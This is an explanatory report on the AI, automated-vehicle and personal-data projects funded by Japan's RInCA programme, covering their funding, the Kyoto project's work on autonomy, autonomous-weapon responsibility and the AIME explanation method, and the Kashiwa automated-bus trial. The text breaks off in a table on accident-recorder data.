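# AI research funded by Japan's RInCA programme: the projects and their findings

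## What is RInCA, and which of its projects deal with AI?

Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) is a Japanese public funding programme for research on the ethical, legal and social issues that new technologies raise. The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX) has run it since fiscal 2020, which began in April 2020. RISTEX is part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, and supports work on concrete social problems in which natural scientists work with people from the humanities, the social sciences and the places where the problems arise. RInCA's grants cover subjects including cultured meat, experimental treatment of the fetus, decarbonisation and flying cars. A handful concern artificial intelligence, automated machines or personal data.

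The abbreviations ELSI and RRI appear throughout the programme's documents. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues (or implications) of a technology. RRI, responsible research and innovation, is the practice of dealing with those issues during the research, together with the people it will affect. In the programme's mid-term activity report, *中間評価用資料（活動報告書）*, Karasawa Kaori (唐沢, 2023), the social psychologist who supervises RInCA, traces ELSI to the US Human Genome Project. From 1990 the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health put 3 to 5% of that project's yearly budget into ELSI research, and later American programmes copied the arrangement. Karasawa writes that RRI developed mainly in Europe, out of ELSI and an older tradition of involving citizens in decisions about science. Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, RRI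 had five parts: public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education.

Karasawa complains that in Japan, developers build a technology and put it to use before anybody asks about ethics, law or responsibility. RInCA is meant to raise those questions earlier. Its official goal is to develop "practical collaborative models", meaning tested ways for ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to work alongside engineers. Other teams could then copy these models.

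On the programme's English page, Karasawa writes that such research should not take the introduction of a technology for granted, but also that nobody should use it "to put the brakes on R&D". These two requirements are in tension, because a team's conclusion that a technology should not be built would be consistent with the first but hard to reconcile with the second.

### What RInCA funds and how it chooses

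RInCA does not fund technology development. RISTEX's *Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) Call for R&D Proposals* (2025) lists three types of desired results. The first is concrete measures, such as proposals for legislation, compensation schemes or codes of conduct. The second is methods for getting ethical and legal findings back to the laboratory early. The third is archives and case studies of "trans-science" problems, which are questions that people can put to science but that science alone cannot answer, like those after the Fukushima accident. Since 2021 RISTEX has wanted projects to combine methods with concrete measures, because the first call drew too many proposals that were only about science communication.

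Karasawa chooses the projects with the help of nine advisers, among them a philosopher, a practising lawyer and a director from Japan Tobacco's D-LAB. The panel reads the written proposals, interviews a shortlist, and then Karasawa meets the likely winners to settle conditions. The 2025 call has seven criteria:

- a fit with the programme's goal, and a definite technology or issue to study
- a reasoned case for the work, with a picture of what should follow from it
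- originality, judged against research in Japan and abroad
- likely impact, whether academic, public or industrial
- awareness of the obstacles, with plans for meeting them
- real working ties with laboratories and stakeholders, or specific plans to form them
- a sensible budget, length and set of milestones

Applicants can earn extra credit for, among other things, results that could travel beyond Japan and a plan for training young researchers.

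A full project in the 2025 call could last from one to three and a half years, with direct costs of 6 to 12 million yen a year. JST's *研究開発プロジェクト提案書* (2025), the application form, caps the total at 36 million yen. The host institution receives about 30% on top for overheads. Most of the full projects that began in 2020 and 2021 had somewhat larger grants of around 40 million yen each.

A feasibility study is a much smaller project that prepares a proposal for a full one. It lasts about six months and usually costs 3 to 5 million yen. Teams that receive one must in principle apply to the next call. The panel can also offer a feasibility study to a team that applied for a full project if its plan seemed unready, and it did so eight times in the first three years.

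According to the award lists, four of the five full projects from 2021 and five of the six from 2022 had started as feasibility studies, though Karasawa counts three for 2021. The exception in 2021 was the Kyoto University project on AI.

According to RISTEX's *中間評価用資料 別紙*, the annex to the mid-term report, the programme made 18 awards from 68 proposals in 2020, 11 from 41 in 2021 and 10 from 41 in 2022, or roughly one in four each year. Full projects were harder to get in the first two rounds, when six of 35 proposals and then five of 29 succeeded, than in 2022, when six of 24 did.

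For the later years, RISTEX's *News & Events* page lists only the awards: six in 2023, six in 2024 and two in 2025. The programme's English front page still lists 17 projects and 22 feasibility studies, but that total stops at fiscal 2022. The English project list and the grant list that JST (2024) published together show 25 full projects and 28 feasibility studies, or 53 awards in all. The classification of one of the 28 is slightly uncertain. Five of the six studies from 2023 and 2024 have the Japanese words for "feasibility study" in their titles. The sixth, on renewable energy, does not, but its absence from the list of full projects suggests that it is also a feasibility study.

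RInCA will make no new awards in 2026. RISTEX's guidelines for this year's call, *2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領* (2026), cover two other programmes, one on local problems and one on care. RInCA's existing projects continue, the newest until March 2029.

### The projects on AI, automated machines and personal data

Eight RInCA awards count as AI projects here because they study AI, automated machines or personal data, rather than only using them as tools. The distinction is needed because almost any research project now uses software that could be called AI.

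| Leader and host | Dates | Grant number | Aim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano Kimihiko, University of Tokyo | Sept 2020 – March 2024 | JPMJRX20J4 | Ways to introduce automated driving that suit local conditions, including compensation after accidents | Full project, ended |
| Yonemura Shigeto, University of Tokyo | Sept 2020 – March 2024 | JPMJRX20J5 | Rules for using mobile-phone data against epidemics while protecting privacy | Full project, ended |
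| Usami Makoto, Kyoto University | Oct 2021 – March 2025 | JPMJRX21J1 | Theory of autonomy and of relations between people and AI; a code of conduct for developers | Full project, ended |
| Kano Kei, Shiga University | Oct 2022 – March 2026 | JPMJRS22J1 | Responses to the issues raised by educational technology that uses pupils' data | Full project, term ended |
| Deguchi Yasuo, Kyoto University | Oct 2022 – March 2026 | JPMJRS22J5 | Effects of "smart" digital infrastructure on community ties | Full project, term ended |
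| Inatani Tatsuhiko, Kyoto University | Oct 2023 – March 2027 | JPMJRS23J2 | Issues in close relationships between people and the robots they live with | Full project, running |
| Taguchi Shigeru, Hokkaido University | Sept 2020 – March 2021 | JPMJRX20JF | A shared framework for debating the ethics of creating artificial agents | Feasibility study, ended; no full project followed |
| Takahashi (高橋 史), host not in JST's list | Fiscal 2024 award | JPMJRS24J6 | Issues in the use of AI in mental health | Feasibility study; no full project in 2025 |

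The dates show each project's original term, which RISTEX can extend by up to two years if the results look worth spreading further. Kano and Deguchi each also had a grant in the winter of 2021–22 for a feasibility study on the same subject as their project, so the eight rows represent ten grants.

Deguchi's project is the most debatable entry in the table because its concern is more about social life than about machines. His team worries that digital services encourage people to think of themselves as self-sufficient and so lose sight of why they need a community. But the feasibility study behind the project was explicitly about AI, robots and electronic government in smart cities, and the full project set out to test digital tools in the city of Echizen and along a Tokyo railway line. Taguchi's study also extends beyond AI, since his "artificial agents" include brain organoids, which are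 small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory.

Four other projects come close to dealing with AI. Tanaka Mikihito's full project at Waseda University used large amounts of media data on COVID-19 as a tool for studying how public arguments about science take shape. Nakazawa Eisuke's project on technologies that steer people's decisions covered brain stimulation, neurofeedback and neuromarketing. Nagai Yukari studied public acceptance of the metaverse, and Osawa Hirotaka studied a workshop method in which experts and novelists invent futures together.

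Two other exclusions are less clear-cut. Genetic data are personal data, so a literal reading of the rule could include Setoyama Koichi's project on genetic discrimination, along with some smaller studies of medical information. But these projects are about medicine and insurance and have little to do with automated systems. Hikasa Takashi's project at Tama University, which runs until March 2028, is about who should have priority in mixed traffic. That traffic may well include automated vehicles, but they are not in the project's title.

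AI in the narrow sense is a small part of RInCA, however these cases are classified. Of the 53 awards, only Usami's project and Takahashi's study have AI in their titles. According to Karasawa's report, planned direct costs for the 17 full projects from the first three rounds were about 650 million yen, including 40.8 million (6%) for Usami's team. Adding the projects on automated driving, phone data, educational technology and smart communities brings the share to about 31%.

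This is partly because RISTEX was funding AI research in a separate area, the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE). HITE ran from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2023 and dealt with the ethical, legal and social issues of information technology. JST's grant list has 34 HITE awards, 13 of which have AI in their Japanese titles. Their topics include legal personhood for AI, its effects on jobs and on unpaid housework, emotion recognition in cities, and monitoring systems in care homes.

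Some people have been involved in both HITE and RInCA. Inatani had a HITE grant to study how to divide legal responsibility in a society of many "species" before RInCA funded his project on robots. Nakagawa Hiroshi, one of RInCA's advisers, led a HITE project on privacy, agency and trust.

A newer programme, on trust in the information society, made its first awards in 2023. Its 2024 awards include projects on trustworthy generative AI and its regulation, on what stops people trusting dialogue systems, and on AI recreations of the dead.

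This division of labour is only part of the explanation. HITE made its last new awards in 2019 and the trust programme made its first in 2023, so for three years RInCA was the only one of the three taking new proposals. RInCA was also open to AI projects. After the special COVID-19 round of 2020, Karasawa declined to favour any field because he feared discouraging other ideas, and the 2025 call lists AI for decision support and generative AI as examples of suitable subjects. Perhaps few people proposed AI projects, or the panel preferred others. We can't tell from the published figures, which sort applicants by discipline and not proposals by technology. RISTEX's 2026 call includes neither RInCA nor the trust programme.

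### The mid-term evaluation

Karasawa wrote the activity report in August 2023 for RISTEX's evaluation committee, so it is the programme's account of itself. It describes unusually close supervision. Each project has two advisers, and in three years the managers made 95 site visits and held 29 long interviews with the teams, asking what future society the research was heading for, whether a different one might be better, and what dystopia the work could lead to. The managers used the answers to draw a map of ELSI keywords for other researchers and the public, but by August 2023 nobody had used it with the public.

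There is less evidence of results. The committee distinguishes outputs (papers, workshops, manuals) from outcomes (changes in what people think and do, or in the law) in definitions that Karasawa attaches to the report. Most of what Karasawa lists as outcomes would count as outputs under these definitions: dialogues with experts, a published set of discussion points on molecular robots, and policy proposals on pandemics. Tanaka's work comes closest to an outcome, since it reached the health ministry's advisory board as official material during the pandemic. Of the projects in the table, only Nakano's appears among the results, with workshops, an international survey and rules of conduct for a society with automated vehicles. Usami's project does not appear, although it was almost two years old by then.

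Karasawa acknowledges several weaknesses in the programme. Applications fell after the first year, and the first two rounds produced no awards in nanotechnology and materials. Some advisers thought six months was too short for a feasibility study because it left them little chance to give advice. When RISTEX tried to attract smaller, cheaper projects by lowering the minimum budget, nearly all applicants still asked for the maximum. Karasawa also thinks individual researchers can't transfer findings from one technology to another without an organisation's support, which is a problem for a programme meant to produce models that others can copy.

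The most important admission for AI research is that RInCA had not funded a single project devoted mainly to conceptual questions about what a society should value. The panel received such proposals but scored them below those that promised a concrete product. Karasawa suggests that RISTEX commission a team to work on these questions every few years instead of relying on open competition. The panel's preference for concrete products may explain why Taguchi's study of artificial agents, which aimed at a framework of basic concepts, never grew into a full project, though Karasawa doesn't make that link. Usami's proposal also contained a good deal of philosophy, but it promised a code of conduct for developers.

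## What did the Kyoto project on AI and human autonomy find?

The legal philosopher Usami Makoto leads the Kyoto project, whose English title is "Autonomy and Affinity in AI Development and Use". Autonomy means a person's capacity to choose and act for themselves, or a machine's capacity to act without human direction. "Affinity" is the team's English word for the relations between people, and between people and AI. The team wanted to work out how AI is changing autonomy and affinity before writing its code of conduct for developers.

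According to the final report that the team wrote for RISTEX, its eleven researchers formed three groups. Legal and political philosophers made up most of the autonomy group. The affinity group had two ethicists and an economist. Three engineers in the development group looked for ethical problems by building systems themselves and by talking to people in companies. The theory was to deal with four things:

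- behaviour-guiding information, such as targeted advertising or an app's advice on health and travel routes
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision
- AI and robots that work alongside people, and may leave workers feeling less needed
- care robots, which may change how older people and their carers relate to each other

Usami's team picked these problems because it expects them to get worse as the technology improves. Japanese legal scholars had written mostly about who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, a problem the team thinks progress will ease because better cars should crash less. But advice from an AI system may become harder to resist as the system gets better at predicting what people will accept.

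The distinction is less clear for weapons. Much of the team's work on them is about misfires, which better targeting should make rarer. But if improved weapons operate with less human supervision, it could become harder to blame anyone for the misfires that remain.

### Does AI guidance undermine autonomy?

Usami worries that behaviour-guiding information makes it hard for people to decide very differently from how they decided in the past, and that they can't notice this happening. He concludes that it is difficult to call this a violation of autonomy as usually conceived. If we reconceive autonomy, we can describe the effect as a "hollowing out" of autonomy (自律空洞化) and start to think about remedies.

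The final report gives this conclusion without the reasoning behind it, but the argument might go as follows. On a common view, people act autonomously when they act on their own desires and nobody coerces or deceives them. Someone who follows an app's route wants to get home quickly and is free to ignore the app. No single recommendation takes a choice away, but after years of recommendations based on past behaviour, a person may seriously consider only the options that the system expected them to like. They would still choose among those options, but their choice would have less influence on what they end up doing.

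Narihara Satoshi, an information lawyer in the autonomy group, reaches a compatible view. He argues that we can't restore autonomy by treating it as an abstract power individuals have apart from society, and should instead rebuild it from people's relationships and circumstances.

A critic could reply that Usami changed the definition to get the conclusion he wanted. Habits, friends and home towns also narrow what people consider, often without their noticing, and we don't usually say that they undermine autonomy. Anyone proposing a new conception has to explain how AI is different. The difference may be that a company designs the influence for its own ends, but then the complaint is partly about manipulation, which the older conception already covers.

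The argument also depends on the factual claim that AI guidance makes it harder for people to depart from their past, but the final report cites no measurement of this. None of Usami's listed papers or talks has behaviour-guiding information in its title. They are mostly about AI judges, facial recognition, unemployment and existential risk.

The development group came closest to running an experiment on the subject. In 2023, Hashiba Ayaka, Okoshi Tadashi and Nakazawa Jin published a study of compulsive social media use in the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan. They assumed that blocking the apps is unrealistic because people need them, so their methods make an app less pleasant to use. This is meant to change the situation in which an impulse arises, so that the user needs less willpower to resist it.

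The final report states that this reduced compulsive use more than existing methods did, but the claim is hard to judge because the report doesn't give the number of participants, the length of the trial or the size of the effect. It is also somewhat odd to defend autonomy with a tool that steers behaviour. The researchers call it a method of self-control, and if users knowingly install it, that would be an important difference from a targeted advertisement.

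### Who is responsible when a weapon misfires?

Matsumoto Masakazu, a political philosopher at Nihon University, asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong people. In his account, an agent can be held responsible only if, roughly, they had control over what happened, knew or could have known what they were doing, and can sensibly be blamed.

Matsumoto applies these conditions to the weapon, its manufacturer and the commander who used it. The weapon selected the target, but blaming or punishing a machine seems pointless. The manufacturer had no control over that attack and may not have been able to foresee it. The commander deployed the weapon but did not choose the target. If nobody meets all three conditions, there is a responsibility gap. Matsumoto concludes that such gaps can occur and suggests filling them with institutions that assign responsibility.

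This matters because of an older argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. According to *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023), Sparrow argues that a war is fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Arai and Matsumoto also mention a reply, similar to Matsumoto's suggestion, that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does.

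The responsibility gap is probably narrower than it first appears. A commander who sends out a weapon with a known error rate chooses to take that risk, and we already blame people for taking unreasonable risks. The hard cases are when the risk was reasonable or nobody could have foreseen the error. An institution can then name someone to pay compensation or lose their job, but it can't give that person control or knowledge they never had. Whether this is enough depends on whether we want responsibility in war for deterrence and compensation, or because somebody must really be guilty.

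The final report attributes this analysis to a paper in English, but no title in its publication list is clearly about responsibility. The dignity argument can be traced to "What's Wrong with 'Death by Algorithm'?", which Matsumoto and Arai Koki, the economist in the affinity group, published in *AI and Society* in 2024. They found that people who call autonomous weapons an affront to human dignity have several different ideas of dignity in mind. Some of these ideas support a promising objection, while others run into difficulties within their own theory, but the final report does not specify which.

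The phrase "death by algorithm" comes from the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) explains the objection behind it, that killing people by machine treats them as objects or pests and so fails to respect their intrinsic worth. But an artillery shell can't respect anyone's worth either, so people who raise this objection need to show what is especially bad about a machine selecting the victim.

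Another version relies on convention, so it depends on what people actually think. If most people see killing by machine as disrespectful, then doing it sends a disrespectful message, whatever the correct theory of dignity is.

### What do people in Japan think of autonomous weapons?

Arai and Matsumoto ran an online survey in June 2022. They received 1,200 responses and kept 445, after removing those from people who had misunderstood the definition of an autonomous weapon or seemed to be answering carelessly.

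Respondents imagined making decisions for Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. If they send soldiers, A has 10 combatant casualties, and B has 100 combatant and 100 civilian casualties. If they send autonomous weapons, A has no casualties and B has 100 in total. A second scenario replaced the autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones, and a third replaced Country A with Japan.

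| Scenario | Would use the weapons | Would not | Hard to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Country A | 217 (48.8%) | 107 (24.0%) | 121 (27.2%) |
| Remotely operated weapons, Country A | 254 (57.1%) | 92 (20.7%) | 99 (22.2%) |
| Autonomous weapons, defence of Japan | 260 (58.4%) | 88 (19.8%) | 97 (21.8%) |

Arai and Matsumoto had expected most people to reject autonomous weapons, but twice as many would use them as would not. Men were more willing than women (the odds for women were about 44% of those for men), but age made no clear difference. The most common reason for using the weapons was fewer casualties among A's own combatants, which 101 people chose, while 79 chose fewer civilian casualties. Of the 107 people who refused, 51 chose the reason that killing by machines is against human dignity, and 31 chose the reason that machines can't be held responsible for misfires.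 These two main reasons match Matsumoto's two philosophical questions, although respondents were picking from a short list.

Arai and Matsumoto randomised only the order of the scenarios and questions, although they call the survey a randomised controlled experiment. Every respondent saw all three scenarios, and the autonomous weapons always came with fewer casualties. The survey therefore can't separate approval of autonomous weapons from a preference for 100 casualties over 210.

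They also report that the differences between the scenarios are not statistically significant, but don't say how they tested this. An ordinary comparison of the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.01 for remotely operated against autonomous weapons, and about 0.004 for the defence of Japan. Researchers would normally call both differences significant. A different test is needed because the same people answered all the questions, but it would probably make the differences clearer. Respondents seem to have cared whether a human was in control.

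Strangely, 165 people (37%) thought the autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties in Country B. That is impossible in the scenario as the paper prints it, because Country B's total casualties with the weapons equal its civilian casualties without them. Either these people misread the scenario, despite the quality check, or they didn't believe the numbers. Of the 153 people who expected fewer civilian casualties, 119 would use the weapons, compared with 68 of the 165 who expected more.

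Arai and Matsumoto write that public opinion used to be negative and "now tends to be rather positive". Their single survey, in Japan, can't show a change over time, and the earlier survey they compare it with was Dutch and asked different questions. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study from 2026, observational studies often find opposition, while American experiments suggest that support depends on context. The Japanese results fit the experimental findings quite well. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment from 2023, has a more informative design here because it examines how attitudes respond to worries about accidents, responsibility and dignity.

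### Care robots and work

Arai and Usami also ran an online survey on care robots, with a pilot followed by a large main round. According to the final report, both surveys allowed the team to distinguish universal tendencies from Japanese peculiarities, but the report gives no sample size or results for the care robot survey that would let a reader check this. It lists the English paper on that survey as forthcoming.

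The affinity group's other work was more general. Inaba Shinichiro, a social ethicist, argued that AI is becoming less a separate tool and more a part of people's environment, and he looked to debates about farming and land ownership to understand this change. Kanzaki Nobutsugu extended the idea of "sustainable AI" beyond electricity supply to include alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people want.

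The team gave AI in the workplace the least attention of the four subjects. They discussed German policy with an outside labour researcher, and Usami wrote a book chapter on digitisation and unemployment, but the final report describes no finding about how workers relate to the machines they work with.

### How AIME explains a model's decisions

Nakanishi Takafumi, a data scientist at Musashino University, led the development group. His main contribution was Approximate Inverse Model Explanations (AIME), a method for explaining why a machine-learning model gives the answers it does. He published it in *IEEE Access* in 2023. The method is relevant to autonomy because people who can see the reasons for an AI system's output can judge it for themselves.

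In *Approximate Inverse Model Explanation(AIME)の概要とその展開*, Nakanishi Takafumi (中西, 2024) contrasts AIME with two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Both work forwards, from inputs to output, whereas AIME works backwards from an output to the inputs that typically go with it. Nakanishi reasons that this should be simpler because outputs usually have less structure than inputs.

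Suppose X is a table of data with one row per feature and one column per case. Run every case through the model and put its predictions in a second table, Ŷ, with one row per class. AIME looks for a matrix A† that approximately turns the predictions back into the data, so that X ≈ A†Ŷ. The solution is:

A† = XŶᵀ(ŶŶᵀ)⁻¹

Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. Each number in A† measures how strongly one feature goes with one class across the whole dataset.

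As a small example, take four passengers on the *Titanic* and a model that looks only at sex.

| Passenger | Woman | First class | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | survives |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | survives |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | dies |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | dies |

XŶᵀ adds up each feature within each predicted class. The sums are 2 women and 2 first-class passengers among the predicted survivors, and 0 women and 1 first-class passenger among the predicted dead. Multiplying by (ŶŶᵀ)⁻¹ divides these sums by 2, the size of each class, which gives 1 and 1 for survival and 0 and 0.5 for death. When a model gives yes-or-no predictions like these, A† is a table of each feature's average within each predicted class.

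Nakanishi gets three more explanations from the same matrix. The column for each class is its "representative instance", which for survival is a woman travelling first class. To explain a single prediction, AIME multiplies that column by the passenger's values, which gives passenger 1 a score of 1 for being a woman and 1 for travelling first class. If the model outputs probabilities, AIME first mixes the columns in those proportions. The third explanation is a plot of how similar all the cases are to each representative instance, which shows how easily the classes separate.

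The example also shows that AIME can assign importance to features that are associated with a prediction but that the model did not use. The model did not use ticket class, yet AIME rated it as important as sex because the women happened to travel first class. Subtracting each feature's average beforehand reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

According to TMCnet (2024), which carried the press release, experiments on tabular data, handwritten numbers and text showed AIME to be more robust when features are correlated. That is plausible in the sense that the calculation stays stable, since it never inverts the table of features. But AIME can still give several correlated features credit that belongs to only one. Nakanishi's overview also describes AIME as needing less computation than LIME and SHAP and being easier to interpret, but gives no figures for either comparison.

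Nakanishi's example using real *Titanic* data shows how rough the approximation can be. The representative non-survivor is 1.018 male and −0.018 female, which is impossible for a real passenger. The method allows such values because it assumes a linear relationship. He has since produced variants that address some of the method's weaknesses. PCAIME is for data with many features and complex interactions, and *HuberAIME* describes a version for data with serious outliers.

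AIME can still help catch mistakes. In one of Nakanishi's examples, an image classifier correctly identifies an aeroplane from its nose, wings and tail. It also correctly identifies a bird, but from the background. A test of accuracy alone would count both as successes.

The AIME software is free for research and requires a commercial licence for other uses, according to PyPI's *AIME implementation for XAI*. Yano, Nakanishi and Ikuno (2026), in *MRI sex classifier via Approximate Inverse Model Explanations*, applied AIME to a model that classifies brain scans as male or female with 98.2% accuracy on 114 validation cases. AIME linked the outer regions to "male" and the central ones to "female". This might partly reflect head size, but AIME alone can't show whether it does.

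### The code of conduct

The code was the project's main practical goal. The team first collected existing codes from international bodies, governments and private organisations, and found that most describe what an AI system must be like but neglect how to check that it is. A company can promise that its AI is fair without deciding who assesses fairness, at what stage, or what happens if the system fails. The Kyoto code was therefore meant to set out the procedure a company should follow to assess its own AI. The team intended it to be in Japanese and English, to supplement other codes, and to reconcile international rules with local business culture.

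Under the code, developers would also be asked to accept some ethical responsibility even for autonomous machines whose reasoning they can't follow. This is the part of the code closest to Matsumoto's responsibility gap, though the final report doesn't specify how much responsibility developers should accept, or for what.

It is unclear whether the team published the code. The report's summary says it did, but the body says that in January 2025 the code was almost finished and due that spring on the software platform GitHub and Usami's laboratory website. RISTEX's ex-post evaluation of May 2025 also describes the code as published in one passage and forthcoming in another. The project's page on the laboratory site, Kyoto University's *Autonomy and Affinity in AI Development and Use*, still describes the project as "in progress" and shows no code.

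In January 2025, the team was also in the last stage of preparing a Japanese book for general readers, with a chapter from every member. A search in December 2026 found neither the code nor the book, though the book may have appeared under a title that the final report doesn't give. Plans for the English volume were less definite. It would collect papers from a February 2025 workshop whose speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher John Danaher.

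### The publication count and the official verdict

The final report lists 31 peer-reviewed papers and 15 others, but these totals are a poor measure of how much the team learned about autonomy and affinity. Judging by their titles, three of the 31 are about the four chosen subjects (the two on weapons and the one on social media). Another six are about AIME or related methods, and several more deal with AI, privacy or digital regulation.

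The rest include papers on wars of subsistence, COVID-19 rules, classical Japanese poetry, telling real smiles from fake ones, and a mixed-reality app that encourages people to vacuum. Of the 15 papers without peer review, three mention AI or ChatGPT in their titles. Some of the others may be good, but they are better evidence that the researchers were productive than that the project was.

As evidence of academic impact, the report cites lively discussion at conferences and an award nomination for Arai's article on competition rules in digital markets. Narihara sat on a government working group on AI in local authorities and on a committee on generative AI in the city of Nobeoka, where he advised officials to redesign their work around what residents need rather than adopt AI for its own sake. The report doesn't say whether they followed the advice.

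In the ex-post evaluation, Karasawa and the programme's nine advisers conclude that the project achieved "certain results" (一定の成果) and largely met its goals, whereas the team had declared its theoretical goal fully achieved. The evaluators' own programme had selected and supervised the project. They call the theoretical work academically important and praise the cooperation with researchers abroad.

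RISTEX's evaluators wanted a clearer account of how the team had arrived at the code, an outside check on whether it was sound, and some idea of who would use it and in what situations. They also found it hard to see how the three groups' studies supported any common claim. The team's largest question was what kind of people we want to be, and its provisional answer was that humans should flourish alongside AI by rebuilding their autonomy and their relations with others. The evaluators noted that the team never reconsidered whether autonomy and affinity were the right framework.

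## What have the projects on automated vehicles and companion robots found?

Usami's team set accident liability aside because it expects better cars to ease the problem. Nakano Kimihiko, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, thinks the problem will remain. In his project's final report, *ELSI を踏まえた自動運転技術の現場に即した社会実装手法の構築* (中野), he argues that a machine that takes over human perception and judgement will make mistakes too. Traffic accidents killed 2,678 people in Japan in 2023, and society tolerates this partly because drivers take the blame and the law guarantees victims compensation. Nakano thinks people should also accept fatal accidents caused by a machine if the machine is safer and there is an accepted way to settle claims, though he allows that human dignity might be a separate objection.

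Three universities divided the work. Tokyo ran a bus trial and held discussions with residents, Meiji University worked on law and insurance, and the University of Tsukuba studied public attitudes.

### The bus trial in Kashiwa

The bus began running in November 2019 between a railway station and the university's campus in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, with up to four return trips each weekday. It ran at Level 2, meaning a driver sat at the wheel and remained in charge. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions and needs no driver. Japan has allowed Level 4 driving, with a permit, since 2023.

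Nakano's team fitted the bus with a recorder that saved video and the driver's actions whenever the driver intervened. Drivers intervened about once every 2 km, often at junctions and crossings or to get around parked vehicles. They used the accelerator more than the brake or the steering wheel, and Nakano concludes that they worried most about holding up other traffic.

The bus was therefore often too cautious for the road, but the figures don't show how safe it was. Some interventions were routine, because at first the bus received no information from traffic lights and the driver had to brake at every red one. In the project's annual report for fiscal 2022, Nakano planned to count how often drivers braked to avoid danger, but the final report doesn't give this number or compare the journeys before and after February 2023, when the bus began to exchange data with roadside equipment.

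After the project ended, RISTEX's evaluators called its results "sufficient" but objected that Kashiwa is close to ideal for automated driving, so the trial probably missed problems that would arise elsewhere.

### What residents and survey respondents thought

Fifteen residents rode the bus in March 2021 and then joined an online workshop, which about 4,500 people watched. Fifteen secondary-school pupils took part in a similar event in 2022. In 2023, 32 people watched a film about the bus and then rode it, and Nakano reports that their attitudes became more positive overall. He gives no figures, and there was no comparison group. Passengers also learn very little about the risk of rare accidents from one smooth ride.

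The team learned more from its "philosophical dialogues", in which people discussed why they value getting around before they discussed automated driving. Some sessions were for particular groups: people with visual impairments, high-school pupils, and residents of Takachiho, a rural town in Miyazaki. Participants raised issues that earlier questionnaires had left out, such as how children in the countryside get about. In January 2024 the team published a manual, worksheets and slides so that schools and local governments could run their own workshops.

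The Tsukuba group, led by the transport researcher Taniguchi Ayako, ran most of the surveys. Nakano's annual report for fiscal 2021 (中野, 2022) summarises several of them:

| Subject | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars that swerve onto the pavement to avoid a crash | 1,000 | About half found this unacceptable, even in cases that traffic law permits |
| Whether automated cars should expect pedestrians to break the rules | 350 students | 82% said yes |
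| How people might spend their travel time in automated cars | 1,000 | Some of it might become dull time-filling instead of something they value |
| The automated bus in Sakai, a town in Ibaraki | 320 residents near the route | Those who had ridden it were more favourable |

The last result can't show that riding the bus changed anyone's mind, because people who already liked the idea were probably more likely to try it.

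Taniguchi's group also asked people in Japan, Germany and Britain about an accident in August 2021, when an automated bus hit an athlete in the Tokyo Paralympic village. About 70% of Japanese respondents said it had not changed their view of automated vehicles, while about 30% of Germans said they had become strongly opposed. In Britain, just over 40% said they had become more opposed, but just over 30% said they had become more favourable. An accident is unlikely to make people more favourable, so some respondents may have been giving their general opinion instead of describing a change.

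The project's publication list has six peer-reviewed papers and 23 others. The studies of swerving and of pedestrians are among the 23.

A more basic objection to research on acceptance is that it can assume the technology should be introduced. *Automated Driving Technology and ELSI* (Tsutsui, 2022) sets out future issues for the field, which according to the annual report include avoiding that assumption and questioning the car-based transport system itself. Tsutsui was a member of Nakano's team. Nakano responds that industry is prone to this bias and that universities can correct it by leading the research. But his project's first goal was to guide citizens to an "appropriate understanding" of automated driving, which is hard to distinguish from persuading them.

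### How did Japan come to accept cars?

Taniguchi hoped that the history of ordinary cars would help answer this question for automated ones. She had outlined a study of newspapers and television in a 2019 talk, before the grant. Her group then published a paper on how programmes by the broadcaster NHK dealt with road accidents during Japan's post-war boom, and another on the reasons newspapers gave for introducing automated driving.

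The final report doesn't give either paper's findings. Old cinema newsreels showed muddy roads and narrow bridges but contained too little to analyse on their own. The group moved on to *Hajimete no Otsukai*, a television show in which small children run errands alone, and collected data on accidents, travel and the age at which children first go out alone on errands. The final report gives no results from that work either. Nakano's claim that compensation law helped people to accept cars is plausible, but the project assumed it and the historical study didn't establish it.

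### From a broken elbow to compensation

Yoshida Naoyoshi, a lawyer in the Meiji group, had worked out much of the group's approach to accident claims before the grant began. *自動運転車の作動状態記録装置の課題と紛争解決* (Yoshida, 2020) describes an invented accident for a mock trial.

A motorist with a burst tyre stops on a main road in Gunma, puts out a warning triangle and crouches to change the wheel. An automated vehicle approaches at 40 km/h. Its program leaves at least 80 cm when passing a person, but it doesn't recognise the crouching figure as a person, so it plans to pass at 40 cm without slowing. The motorist stands up and turns in surprise. The vehicle's mirror breaks the motorist's elbow, and the vehicle drives on.

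The motorist claims against the manufacturer for a defective product, and against the operating company and its manager under the civil code and the law on compensation for vehicle accidents. They reply that the vehicle detected nobody and that the motorist caused the accident by stepping into its path. There is no driver to give evidence. The safety standard Yoshida describes requires a recorder, but mainly to record when the system changed state, asked a human to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre.

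| Question in dispute | Required record | Yoshida's proposed record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the automated system on? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the motorist step into the vehicle's path? | No | Video |
| What did the system take the motorist for? | No | Type and distance of each detected object, and the image as the AI classified it |
| Did the vehicle slow down or steer away? | No | Speed, braking and steering |

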